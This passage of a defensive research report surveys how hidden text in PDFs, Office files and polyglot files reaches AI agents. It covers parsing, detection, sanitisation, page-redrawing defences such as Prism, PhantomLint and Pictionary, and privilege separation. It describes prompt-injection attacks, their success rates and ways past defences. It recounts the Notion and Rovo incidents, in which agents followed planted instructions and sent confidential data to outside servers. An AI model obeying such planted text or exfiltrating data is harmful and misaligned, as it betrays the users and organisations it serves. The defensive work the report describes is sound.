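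*Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reviews two tests of this weakness. In a 2012 study by Jana and Shmatikov, mixed-format files evaded 20 of 36 malware detectors. In 2020, Bridges and colleagues tested four leading commercial products on 199 malicious files that were valid both as pictures and as Java programs, and the products detected none. Koch and colleagues suspect, but cannot prove, that the products treated the files as pictures and never examined the programs.

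They also recount a demonstration by Popescu that bears more directly on the clerk's work. An attacker sends someone a request for a bank transfer. The recipient's computer opens it as a PDF showing the correct amount, and the recipient approves it with a digital signature. But the file is also a valid picture of the same request with a much larger amount, and the bank sees that version because its program opens the file as a picture. The signature is still valid because the file hasn't changed. It doesn't guarantee that both programs display the same thing.

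Criminals and state-backed groups have also used mixed-format files. Koch and colleagues searched public threat reports between November 2022 and January 2023 and found 30 such files and 15 attacks using them. The attacks included some linked to IcedID, a widespread program for stealing banking details, and some linked to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The attackers used the files to get malicious software past a scanner, not to show a reader false text.

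Tools that identify file types do not reliably catch mixed-format files. Koch and colleagues tested five such tools, using a score that falls with both missed files and false alarms. The best tool scored 93.32% at detecting mixed-format files and 83.74% at naming all of their formats. A detector that the researchers trained scored above 99% on both tasks. However, they generated its training and test files with the same program, which imitated the attacks in their survey, so it may not score as well on files that combine formats in other ways.

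In LangSec terms, a file that is both a valid PDF and a valid picture belongs to two languages, so a recogniser for either format can correctly accept it. The error comes when one program checks the file as a picture and another then uses it as something else. Checking every file against every known format would prevent this, but Jana and Shmatikov judged that it would take too much computing time.

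There is almost no evidence on how AI agents handle mixed-format files. Koch and colleagues tested malware tools and file identifiers, and there appears to be no published test in which an agent received such a file. An ingestion pipeline has to identify a file's type before it can choose an extractor, but it is unknown how commercial pipelines do this, or whether they would identify a mixed-format file differently from the program on the clerk's computer.

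Both Office studies used only valid files that opened normally, so they do not fill this gap. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* excludes malformed packages, although it cites a 2025 study by You, Chen and colleagues on how programs can read the same ZIP archive differently. Every modern Office file is a ZIP archive, but nobody seems to have tested whether those differences affect what an agent reads.

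## Strict parsing: what a correct reader can and cannot rule out

Strict parsing could mean any of three things. The ingestion pipeline could reject every file that breaks the rules of its format. It could accept only files that use a small, simple subset of the format, and reject even valid files that go beyond it. Or it could require the extracted text to match the page a person sees.

A recogniser can check whether a file is valid, or belongs to a simple subset, by testing it against a single grammar. Checking whether the extracted text matches the displayed page is a different kind of task, because software has to read the file twice, once as a viewer would and once as the extractor does, and compare the results.

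Going by Liu and Ming's catalogue of 25 PDF gaps, strict parsing could close at most six. Those six depend on a font that lacks part of its description. Viewers accept such a file, but a strict recogniser would reject it wherever the standard requires the missing part. The other 19 gaps appear to use features that the standard permits, such as replacement text, invisible text and freedom to store words in any order, so even a perfect PDF recogniser would accept them.

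A strict parser accepts an invisible paragraph because its syntax is as valid as a visible one's. It also accepts a table that assigns the wrong letter to a shape, since a program would have to look at the shape to find the error. *Processing Dangerous Paths* (2021) examined more familiar kinds of attack that also rely on legitimate parts of the PDF standard instead of programming mistakes, and found that 26 of 28 popular PDF programs were vulnerable to at least one.

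### A smaller version of PDF

A PDF is a collection of objects, such as pages and fonts, with a table that gives the position of each object in the file. If the table is damaged, the standard allows a reader to rebuild it by scanning the whole file. Two readers that do this differently can produce different documents from the same file. A program can also save changes to a PDF by adding new objects to the end and leaving the old ones in place, which is another feature that readers can interpret differently.

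Endignoux, Levillain and Migeon (2016), in *Caradoc*, tested PDF readers on files that they had written by hand to have unusual structures. Some of these files could make a reader fail, and *Caradoc* reports that others looked different from one reader to the next. The researchers then wrote a validator, also called Caradoc, that accepts only a restricted version of PDF. It works at three levels:

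1. It checks the file against a formal grammar that leaves out saved changes and some other complications, and rejects damaged files instead of repairing them.
2. It checks that every object is of the kind that other objects expect. If a page refers to a font, for example, the reference must lead to a font.
3. It checks the structure as a whole. The pages of a PDF should form a tree, but the format's notation also allows loops, and a program that follows a loop may never stop.

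In 2014, Bogk and Schöpl tried to write a PDF parser and prove it correct. They had to add rules against loops before they could complete the proof, according to *caradoc* (Endignoux and Levillain, 2017, in French).

Endignoux and Levillain ran the validator on 10,000 PDFs collected through random web searches. They tested the files as they were, then again after using Caradoc to try to rewrite them in the restricted form.

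| Stage reached | Original files | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Caradoc could parse the file | 1,465 | 9,829 |
| Every object was of the expected kind | 548 | 2,105 |
| The file passed every check | 457 | 1,891 |

Fewer than 5% of the original files passed, and 85% failed at the grammar, mostly because they used common features that the restricted version excludes. After rewriting, most of the failures occurred because the validator was unfinished. Only 1,575 files contained an object of the wrong kind, while about 6,100 others used kinds of object that Caradoc could not yet check. A firm that adopted this rule without rewriting files first would have to reject most of its suppliers' invoices.

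In return, the firm would get files with an unambiguous structure. Endignoux and Levillain think it very likely that all readers find the same structure in a file that passes, and call this a good start. The slides for the 2016 talk by Endignoux and colleagues describe accepted files as "clean", which is too strong because that version did not check fonts or page contents. The later version also checks the drawing instructions, but a valid instruction can still draw white text on a white page.

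### A clearer standard

From 2018 to 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a much larger programme called SafeDocs, managed by Sergey Bratus, who had co-authored several early LangSec papers. *A SafeDocs update* (Wyatt, 2020) describes LangSec as the programme's philosophy. DARPA's *SafeDocs* (2025) states an ambition to eliminate 80% of the vulnerabilities in software that takes in data. DARPA presents this figure as a target, not a measured result.

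PDF was a natural test case. *Room for Disagreement*, by Galois, a company that took part, counts about 60 PDF viewers in use, and their programmers all work from a standard that no single program defines. That standard runs to 1,000 pages and refers to more than 70 other documents (DARPA, 2023). The SafeDocs teams proposed 117 edits to remove ambiguities from it, and the standards body ISO had approved solutions to 88 of them by June 2023. The programme ended later that year, according to the PDF Association (2023), the industry body that worked with DARPA on the format.

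The teams also produced the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables that list the kinds of object in a PDF, what each may contain and which values are allowed. The PDF Association still updates the model when the standard changes. A programmer can use it to check whether a font's description is complete, instead of working out the requirements from the standard's thousand pages of prose.

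Liu and Ming used the same model to search for places where two programs might differ. Better wording in the standard would remove some of these places, but many exist by design, because the standard does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to agree. DARPA wanted people to be able to open documents and trust what they saw on their screens, and a file can meet that goal even if its extracted text differs from the displayed page.

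### Comparing two readings of one file

LangSec researchers had already seen this kind of mismatch in signed documents. Ali and colleagues discuss a 2020 attack in which a person signs a PDF after seeing one version of the page, and the recipient sees another version with a signature that still appears valid. They call this a semantic differential, a gap between the "virtual piece of paper" on the screen and the structure that the software parses. Software could prevent the attack by rejecting any PDF changed after signing, but they think this may be too harsh, because people have good reasons to fill in a form after someone has approved it. They would prefer software that lets users tell two documents apart when their meanings differ.

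For an agent, the requirement is that

X(D) ≈ V(D)

where X(D) and V(D) are again the claims in the extracted text and on the visible page, and ≈ means that the two differ only in ways that a written policy allows. A text that is both sound and complete meets this requirement.

Checking that two parsers agree on one file is much easier than proving that they always agree. The pipeline can run both parsers on the invoice when it arrives and compare the results. Applegate and Kellas found discrepancies between pickle readers this way, without needing a specification, according to the abstract published by the LangSec Workshop.

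A check that a particular viewer and extractor agree on a file is also a recogniser, since the files that pass form a language. But the obvious way to recognise that language is to run both programs, and it may change whenever a vendor updates either of them. Nobody could publish a grammar for it like the one Endignoux and colleagues published for their restricted PDF.

The pipeline also needs a substitute for V(D), because the clerk can't report what every page shows. Liu and Ming propose comparing the two views as a long-term defence for PDFs but did not build a complete system. Li built such a system, called Prism, for Office files.

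### Reconstructing the view of an Office file

Prism relies on the fact that the Office standard determines most of what a person sees. A program can therefore work out much of the human view from the file, without drawing it, in five steps:

1. Collect all the pieces of text in the document, such as paragraphs, cells and footers.
2. Remove the pieces that the ordinary view hides.
3. Convert stored values into the form in which Office displays them.
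4. Arrange the pieces in the order that the standard defines.
5. Join them into one text for the model.

If the clerk's invoice were a spreadsheet, Prism would drop a hidden row and replace a stored 1,000,000 with the 1,000 shown on screen. Some of the rules depend on context. Prism removes white text only if the page behind it is also white, and it includes a footer only if the document's body refers to it.

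The standard does not specify the position of every element on the page. In one of Li's examples, a Word paragraph reads "the contract is valid" and a floating text box contains the word "not". Whether a person reads that the contract is valid depends on where the program places the box. In such cases, Prism renders the document with two separately developed programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look. A vision model transcribes each image, and Prism compares the transcripts. If they agree, Prism uses their shared text order. If they differ, it flags that part as ambiguous.

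Drawing every document would be simpler but slow, and the drawing might be wrong, as when one of the two programs misread the display rule in Li's budget spreadsheet. Prism avoids such errors by working out values and visibility from the standard and using drawings only for layout.

To test whether Prism worked beyond the original examples, Li created 28 more files, seven for each of the four kinds of attack that the five steps handle. An ordinary extractor misread all 28, while Prism recovered what a human reader would see in every one. When three models answered questions about the files, the extractor's text misled them in all 84 answers and Prism's text misled them in none. The files varied in wording, values and where they stored text, so Prism was not just recognising known examples. But they all used mechanisms that Li had designed Prism to handle, so the results do not show how well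 it would work on a new one.

Li tested layout on 26 slides. Fourteen had a single clear reading order, and Prism recovered it each time, including on the eight attack slides. The two drawing programs gave different results for only one slide, where two text boxes completely overlapped, and Prism flagged it.

A developer can replace the extractor with Prism or keep the extractor and use Prism to check its output. Checking suits coding agents better, because they choose their own tools for opening files. As a checker, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. With so few files, the true rate for similar documents could be from about 1% to 6%. Several of the five contained a real divergence, such as text beyond the edge of a slide, so a firm might still want to know about them. To avoid flagging harmless slides, the checker ignores some changes in line order, so it misses some attacks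 that a full replacement would handle.

The five steps take about 0.5 milliseconds per document, while drawing and transcribing take about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations contain something that needs drawing. The average time would then be about half a second for a spreadsheet, 2.5 seconds for a Word document and 12 seconds for a presentation.

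### What Prism misses

Prism covers presentations least well. The five steps do not yet handle the places where a PowerPoint file can store text, although more than half of the places where Li found that extractors pass on unseen text were in PowerPoint files. This may help explain why the checker flagged only 3 of 83 harmless presentations, even though most presentations in Li's larger survey had speaker notes. Prism also leaves out chart text and printed headers in spreadsheets.

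Text too small to see is a more basic difficulty, because an Office file records the size of its letters but the standard does not define the size at which a person stops noticing them. In a separate test, tiny text got past the five steps and past a version of the drawing stage that read the text stored in the drawn document instead of its picture. Prism itself reads the picture, which should help, but Li has not tested it on tiny text. Letters coloured to match a background image raise the same problem.

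Even if LibreOffice and Quick Look display a file the same way, the clerk may see something different. Li defines the human view in relation to a particular program, and many people will open the file in Microsoft Office. LibreOffice and Quick Look could share a mistake, or both could place a text box where Word would not.

### The price of a warning

For PDFs, Liu and Ming built a quicker, cruder scanner that never draws the page. It searches a file for structures associated with their 25 gaps, such as replacement text, text that a viewer would not draw, and incomplete font information. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper on average, compared with more than 20 seconds for drawing the pages and running OCR.

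The scanner flagged all 25 test files, but this shows only that its rules work as intended, since Liu and Ming wrote each rule to detect a particular gap. Liu and Ming also ran the scanner on seven samples from another group's toolkit. It flagged five and missed two that used methods outside the scope of Liu and Ming's study.

The false-alarm test covered 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. The table gives the share of files with a high-confidence warning, which means that a structure in the file directly changes the extracted text or closely resembles a confirmed gap.

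| Family of gaps | PDFs from the web | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic overrides | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden semantic injection | 0.28% | 0.04% |
| Reading-order splits | 0% | 0% |
| Font-decoding splits | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The 6.81% is about 320 papers. Many scientists typeset with LaTeX, which often embeds fonts without the table that extractors use to identify letters. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these warnings at random and found no attack. With a sample that small, up to about 10% of the warnings could still come from attacks, but LaTeX is a convincing explanation for them.

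Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, ten of which use their fonts to mislead AI reviewers. If the scanner catches all ten and flags 6.81% of the others, it will flag about 690 papers, only ten of them correctly. Rejecting every flagged paper would mean rejecting about 680 legitimate ones because of the software their authors used.

Liu and Ming recommend using the warnings to choose which papers need a proper comparison of text and page. At 20 seconds per paper, comparing all 10,000 would take about 56 hours of computing. Scanning them all and comparing only the 690 with warnings would take less than five. This approach depends on the scanner recognising the structure behind an attack, because a paper that passes the scan gets no further check.

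Warnings about semantic overrides are rare enough that a firm could refuse every file that triggers one. But replacement text also helps blind people read documents, so this rule might disproportionately reject files that someone has deliberately made accessible. A firm can be stricter with invoices from ten regular suppliers, whom it can ask to export the file again, than with CVs from strangers, who may never learn why their applications were rejected.

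### When the text and the page agree

If the comparison worked perfectly, the agent would receive only text that the clerk could see. An invisible item on the invoice and the sixth problem in Howard's quiz would never reach the model, and the agent would read the same total as the clerk. An attacker would have to put an instruction where a person could find it, which would make the attack riskier and give a careful clerk a chance to stop it.

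The instruction might still work, because a complete extraction has to include everything the clerk could read, including small print. Strict parsing can settle whether planted text that a person can't see reaches the model, but not whether the model follows the instructions it reads.

Prism is itself exposed to this risk at one point, the drawing stage, which depends on a vision model to transcribe the page. Li acknowledges that visible text could influence the order in which the model transcribes it, and leaves that problem to future work. The five steps are ordinary code, which will not execute a sentence in the document as an instruction.

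## Sanitisation: removing hidden content or redrawing the page

When strict parsing finds something wrong with the clerk's invoice, the firm has to reject the file or have someone inspect it. Sanitisation instead removes or rewrites parts of the file before the agent uses it. MITRE's *Content Modification*, an entry in a public catalogue of security defences, lists several ways to do this, three of which suit hidden instructions. Software can delete the suspicious parts, rebuild the file from approved parts, or flatten it into something simpler, such as a picture of each page.

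| Operation | What it keeps | What it loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete suspicious text | Everything the detector does not flag | Harmless passages that the detector flags by mistake | Any planted text that the detector misses |
| Rebuild from approved parts | Approved parts, usually including searchable text | Unapproved features, which may include comments or descriptions for blind readers | Invisible text inside an approved part |
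| Redraw the page as an image | Layout, charts, stamps and everything else a person can see | Searchable text, formulas, notes and descriptions for blind readers | Visible instructions, and words too faint or small to notice |

### Deleting what looks suspicious

Deletion removes only the hidden content that the sanitiser finds. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* examined 39,664 PDFs from 75 security agencies in 47 countries and found that only seven agencies sanitised any of their files before publishing them. Of those sanitised files, 65% still contained sensitive hidden information, and some agencies had removed data only at the surface. The agencies were trying to protect their own secrets, but a firm that deletes hidden instructions to protect a language model can fail in the same way.

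Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a detector for hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. It combines a search for suspicious wording with a check of what the page shows:

1. It splits the extracted text into small blocks and works out where on the page each block should appear.
2. It compares each block with a short list of phrases typical of hidden instructions, and ignores blocks that resemble none of them.
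3. It draws the part of the page where a suspicious block should be and runs OCR on the picture.
4. It reports suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the picture.

Neither check would be enough alone, because a paper about prompt injection may quote dozens of attacks in plain view, and a searchable scan contains harmless invisible text. The detector draws only a small region of the page because the same words might appear visibly elsewhere on it.

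Murray ran the detector on 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 ICML conference. It flagged three, all because of OCR errors, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.092%. He also assembled 119 real documents, mostly CVs and preprints, that contained instructions to a model. The detector flagged all 113 in which the instruction was invisible and none of the six in which it was visible.

The perfect score on real documents is less impressive than it looks because Murray found most of them by searching the web for phrases typical of hidden instructions, and some of those phrases closely match the detector's list. Attacks with unfamiliar wording were therefore unlikely to enter the sample. The detector would probably also miss the sixth problem in Howard's quiz, or an invisible paragraph of false news, because neither reads like an instruction to a model and the detector would never draw that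 part of the page.

OCR can also detect text that a person would miss. Murray's OCR program could read nearly white letters on a white page, so he had to blur low-contrast regions to hide such text from it. The detector took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one laptop would need about eight days to check 10,000 submissions.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue in *CrackedPDFs* that many other filters inspect text too late, after the extractor has discarded the position, size and colour that show someone hid it. To test detectors that inspect it earlier, they released a benchmark in July 2026 with 29,322 one-page PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, such as invoices, memos and forms. Of the PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction. The harmless files include look-alikes made from the same base documents as the injected ones, so a detector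 can't score well just by recognising traces of the software that generated the files. All versions of a document stay together in either the training data or the test data.

The table gives results on 2,919 test files.

| Detector | What it examines | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | File structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost, a machine-learning method | File structure only | 0.651 |
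| Hand-written rules | Known warning signs | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression, a simpler method | File structure only | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, a filter from Meta | Extracted text only | 0.390 |

The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged files that really contain an attack, with recall R, the share of attacks that the detector finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The hybrid detector found 971 of the 973 injected files and flagged 78 harmless ones, for a recall of 0.998 and a precision of 0.926. PromptGuard found about a quarter of the injected files.

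Thienpreecha and Subramanian rightly discount the perfect score of a detector that used word frequencies alone. It had learned to spot markers, which no real attacker would add, that their own generator placed around the planted text. They removed the markers before training the hybrid detector.

Nearly all of the hybrid detector's 78 false alarms must have been harmless look-alikes of injected files. The detector was right on 95.9% of the 973 injected files and their 973 look-alikes, so it made 79 or 80 mistakes, of which at most two were missed attacks. It flagged about 8% of the look-alikes and almost none of the other harmless files. A firm's own false alarm rate would depend on how many of its suppliers' PDFs have the same odd features as the look-alikes.

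The detector also performed worse on methods of hiding text that were absent from its training data. When selected letters of a longer text spelled out an instruction, the detector gave the injected file a higher score than its look-alike in 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that the detector would work on arbitrary real PDFs, on scans or against attackers who adapt to it.

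Some extractors have a built-in filter. Liu and Ming tested one, OpenDataLoader, which is advertised as protecting against text that does not show on the page. It removed the planted text for only three of the 11 gaps that rely on invisible text. It also let through altered wording and text in the wrong order, which involve no invisible text. The service for Kimi K2.6 dropped most hidden paragraphs but often kept short hidden pieces attached to a visible line.

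Deletion does not work on spreadsheets such as Li's budget with two totals. Deleting the stored total would leave the model with no total, so the pipeline has to replace it with the displayed value, as Prism does.

Other tools don't examine the file itself, but use a language model to find instructions in the extracted text. Zhang and colleagues compared three of these on GPT-5.4 mini, using three attack texts. Without a defence, at least one text succeeded in 82.1% of cases. PromptLocate, which tries to find and delete the planted passage, left the rate unchanged. DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious documents, reduced it to 64.3%. DataFilter, which rewrites documents, reduced it most, to 32.1%, but the share of ordinary questions that the model answered correctly fell from 98% to 88%. Tests against fixed attacks like these overstate protection, because attackers who adapt can get past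 nearly every defence, as Zhang and colleagues note, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and others, 2025).

### Rebuilding the file from approved parts

Content disarm and reconstruction works without having to recognise an attack. The software takes a file apart, keeps only the kinds of content that a policy approves, and builds a new file from them. Companies mostly use it to remove malicious code from email attachments. It is similar to LangSec's advice to filter old formats down to safe subsets, except that the software repairs a file that breaks the rules instead of rejecting it.

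Sanitisation works well when the danger lies outside the content that people need. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes ImSan, a tool that reads the picture from an image file and saves it as a new image, without copying anything stored before or after the picture or in the file's comment areas. In the earlier example of a bank transfer request that was both a PDF and a picture, the customer and the bank would have seen the same amount if the file had been rebuilt as a picture before anyone opened it. The study did not evaluate commercial rebuilding tools or ways around them.

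An invisible paragraph in an ordinary invoice is harder to remove because it is part of the page's content. MITRE describes rebuilding as removing components that nothing else in the file refers to, but the page refers to this paragraph as it does to the visible ones. The rebuilt invoice could therefore still contain the hidden instruction. A stricter policy could remove all invisible text, but this would include the text layer that makes a scan searchable.

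The policy's author must also decide how to handle text meant only for some readers. Removing picture descriptions protects the model from planted ones, but it also removes the real ones that a blind colleague needs. Removing speaker notes would change most presentations. Unlike redrawing the page as an image, removing hidden content keeps the approved text as text, so the agent can search a long contract or copy an account number exactly.

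### Redrawing the page

Journalists have used redrawing for years to open files from people they don't know. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone* is a free program that opens a document in an isolated environment, turns each page into pixels, and makes a new PDF from them. In the foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*, Dangerzone's creator, Micah Lee, compares this to printing a document and scanning it back in.

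Dangerzone is designed to remove malicious software, but the same process removes invisible text, because that text never becomes pixels. It also removes the misleading text information behind the other PDF gaps. Liu and Ming consider redrawing the strongest defence against all these gaps, if a service applies it consistently.

The service must also withhold the original text from the model. In the split-view tests, models that received both the page image and the extracted text often repeated claims that appeared only in the text. It must also avoid shrinking the images so much that their contents change.

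Redrawing pages as images harms people who depend on the text layer most. *Techniques for WCAG 2.0* (2014), guidance from the web standards body W3C, calls a document made of scanned page images inherently inaccessible. Screen readers cannot read the words aloud, and users cannot select or resize the text. W3C recommends OCR, which Dangerzone can use to add a text layer to the new PDF. OCR works only from the picture, so it cannot bring back an invisible sentence, but it also cannot restore a chart's description and may misread words.

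A firm can avoid most of this loss by giving the model the redrawn copy and leaving the original for its staff. But this treats the displayed page as the human view, which assumes that the person can see it. A blind clerk would hear text from the original while the agent worked from the picture. If the two differed, the clerk and the agent would again have different versions of the invoice.

Redrawing also discards information that the agent may need. An agent that receives a picture of a spreadsheet can report the total but cannot check the formula behind it. For such a task, the firm needs to give the agent the original file and use another defence against hidden instructions.

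The other drawback of redrawing pages is cost. In Gemini's web chat, none of the 25 gaps worked in PDFs of up to 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, even though Liu and Ming had only added harmless pages in front of the altered one. The 21 included all 14 gaps that override or hide text, one of the three that change its order, and six of the eight that depend on fonts. Liu and Ming suggest that the service switches to extracted text because redrawing and reading so many pages is expensive.

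If a service only redraws documents up to a certain length, an attacker can avoid the defence by using a longer one. The service therefore has to redraw every page of every document, by every route into the model. If a file is too long for that, the service should refuse it or warn the user rather than silently switch to text, which removes the protection.

### Why models obey pictures of words less

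Redrawing text as a picture may also weaken instructions that remain legible. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. One was typed and the other was in a picture. When a model received only one instruction, it nearly always complied, in either form. When it received both, it was between 2 and 300 times more likely to follow the typed one, depending on the model.

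Zhang and colleagues built a defence called Pictionary on this difference. It turns all untrusted text, including uploaded documents and the results of tool calls, into pictures of black letters on a white background. The developer's instructions and the user's request remain as text. Developers can add it to an existing model without retraining.

Dangerzone draws the original page, while Pictionary draws the text that the application would otherwise give to the model. If an extractor had picked up an invisible line from the clerk's invoice, Pictionary would draw that line in clear black type. Pictionary makes the model less likely to obey planted text, but the model still receives that text.

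To estimate its worst-case performance, Zhang and colleagues used two automated attack methods and paid seven experts to attempt attacks for a total of 144 hours. They tried every resulting attack text on six models in banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and counted a case as a successful attack if any of the texts worked.

| Model | Attack success rate with text | Attack success rate with pictures |
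|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

In the DirectInject tasks, the user uploads a document containing the planted text. The pooled automated attacks on these tasks succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 100% of cases with text and 17.8% with pictures.

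These are large improvements for some models and almost none for others. The percentages for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with 42 test cases each, which would mean that each model improved on only one case. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained almost defenceless. Developers would have to test the model they use before relying on Pictionary. An agent that can be tricked into making 31% of test payments still shouldn't control a bank account on its own.

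Pictionary also makes some tasks harder. On 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the success rate fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Kimi K2.6. To edit code, a model has to copy parts of the original exactly, and one misread character can break the edit. On customer-service tasks, the drop was at most 2.1 points. Processing an invoice falls between these two cases, because the agent can tolerate a misread word in the description but not a misread digit in the account number.

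A picture usually takes about ten times as many tokens as the text it replaces, but the agent's total cost at most doubled in the tests because its standing instructions and tool descriptions stayed as text.

Zhang and colleagues attribute models' greater tendency to follow typed instructions than instructions in pictures to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples, while pictures mostly appear in training as things to describe. To check this, the researchers tested four openly available models before and after instruction training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 69.0% with text, but only from 0% to 4.8% with pictures. When they then trained three models on harmless instructions presented as pictures, the success rate of attacks through pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

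This makes the explanation convincing, but it also means the protection may not last. Vendors increasingly want agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and training them to do this could also teach them to follow instructions in images.

Zhang and colleagues state that Pictionary does not protect against image-based attacks. If the supplier sends a photograph or scan of the invoice, any instruction in it is already in a picture. The attacker also controls the pixels, whereas with Pictionary the attacker chooses only the words and the defender draws them.

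### Commands that a model reads but does not follow

An average attack success rate can hide the fact that some commands still work when a document is shown as images. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (November 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues asked six models questions about 191 documents, giving each document both as text and as page images. They planted commands telling the model to add a marker after its answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of command, first with text and then with page images.

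| Model | Add a marker | Reformat the answer | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

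Using pictures lowered every compliance rate, but Qwen3-VL-8B still obeyed 77.96% of the commands to replace its answer. A test that only asked it to add a marker would have made it look safe. Gemini, by contrast, often added the marker but almost never replaced its answer.

A command in a picture may fail because the model cannot read it, so Liu and colleagues tested reading and obedience separately. They gave models the same planted passages in three separate tasks: copying out the passage, identifying what it requested, and answering the original question, which showed whether the model obeyed. With commands to add a marker, Gemini copied 91% correctly from the pictures and identified 91%, but obeyed only 38%. With commands to replace the answer, it copied 96% correctly and identified 99%, but obeyed none. Gemini had clearly read most of the commands it did not follow.

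A model can read text correctly and still score low on copying it. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen to copy replacement commands from ordinary text, it obeyed 89 of the 90 instead.

They also ran OCR on the page images and gave Qwen the resulting text, mistakes included. Qwen obeyed the commands to add a marker or reformat the answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 71.0% for the original text and 1.1% for the page images. The much higher rate for garbled text than for clean images suggests that poor legibility doesn't explain why the commands failed in the images.

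If a pipeline redraws pages as pictures and then uses OCR to turn them back into text, it still removes invisible words, but the visible ones regain much of their influence over the model. A developer who wants to remove invisible words and also weaken the influence of visible ones has to give the model the picture itself.

The protection also depends on how the page looks. Larger letters and sharper images each made Qwen more than 25 percentage points more likely to replace its answer. A coarser image made Qwen follow the instructions less often, but it also made its ordinary answers less accurate. Even at the normal settings, Qwen's accuracy on questions that required two separate passages was 62% of its accuracy when given text, although Haiku, Gemini and GLM lost no accuracy.

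Attackers can also try more than one wording. In a separate test that put the commands on a page of their own, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker up to eight attempts per document. For commands to add a marker, Qwen's advantage from reading pictures instead of text shrank from 37 percentage points with one attempt to 3 with eight. Repeated attempts also removed most of Gemini's protection against adding markers and reformatting answers, but GPT-5-nano kept a significant advantage throughout.

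Finally, Liu and colleagues left the pages unchanged and varied whether the user forbade the model to carry out the document's request or allowed it without repeating what it was. With permission, Gemini obeyed every command, in text or in a picture, and Qwen obeyed commands in pictures far more often. Users often give agents this kind of permission. A clerk who asks an agent to follow the payment instructions on an invoice wants it to take an account number from the page and act on it, so redrawing the page as a picture may offer the least protection when the agent is about to send money.

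## Privilege separation: keeping the reader away from the tools

In September 2025, soon after Notion added AI agents to its document application, the security firm CodeIntegrity showed that a PDF could make one of them leak data. Schneier explains in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that the PDF looked like a customer feedback report but contained white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary, the agent followed the hidden text, collected confidential client data and used its web search tool to send the data to an outside server. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a leading model at the time.

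Redrawing the page would have removed the white text, but not an instruction in small print. Privilege separation is meant for cases where a planted instruction gets through and a model obeys it. It splits the system so that the part exposed to untrusted input cannot perform sensitive actions.

### The lethal trifecta

Schneier blames the leak on a combination of abilities that Simon Willison had described three months earlier. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

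- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry data out

Such an agent can read an attacker's order, look up the data and send it away. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents the theft. According to Willison, vendors have usually blocked the agent from sending data out. Notion now asks users to approve suspicious links and links written by the model, and it lets administrators switch off web access. It also improved its detection of planted text, but Willison distrusts such filters because catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

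It can be hard to tell whether an outward route is closed. Rovo is the AI assistant in Atlassian's products, including the task tracker Jira and the document store Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which a user uploaded a file containing a hidden instruction and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo gathered tickets and documents and sent them to the attacker's website through its tool for opening web pages, without asking for approval. The attack worked even when the organisation had switched off web search, because that setting did not disable the page-opening tool. A user who returned to the chat later saw only the suggested ticket changes.

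PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw in May and reported that it was still open on 5 August. Three days later, The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix, and it attributes the finding about the web search setting to PromptArmor alone. Neither the Notion demonstration nor the Rovo report shows that criminals have used these methods.

The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can do harm in other ways. To redirect the clerk's payment, an attacker needs an agent that reads the invoice and controls the payment tool, but the agent doesn't have to reveal any secrets. A firm that checked only for Willison's three abilities could miss this risk.

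### One model plans and another reads

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the powers its job requires. The remote-login program OpenSSH applied it in 2002 by dividing its work between two processes. A process with almost no powers handles data from strangers, and a small second process performs the sensitive steps.

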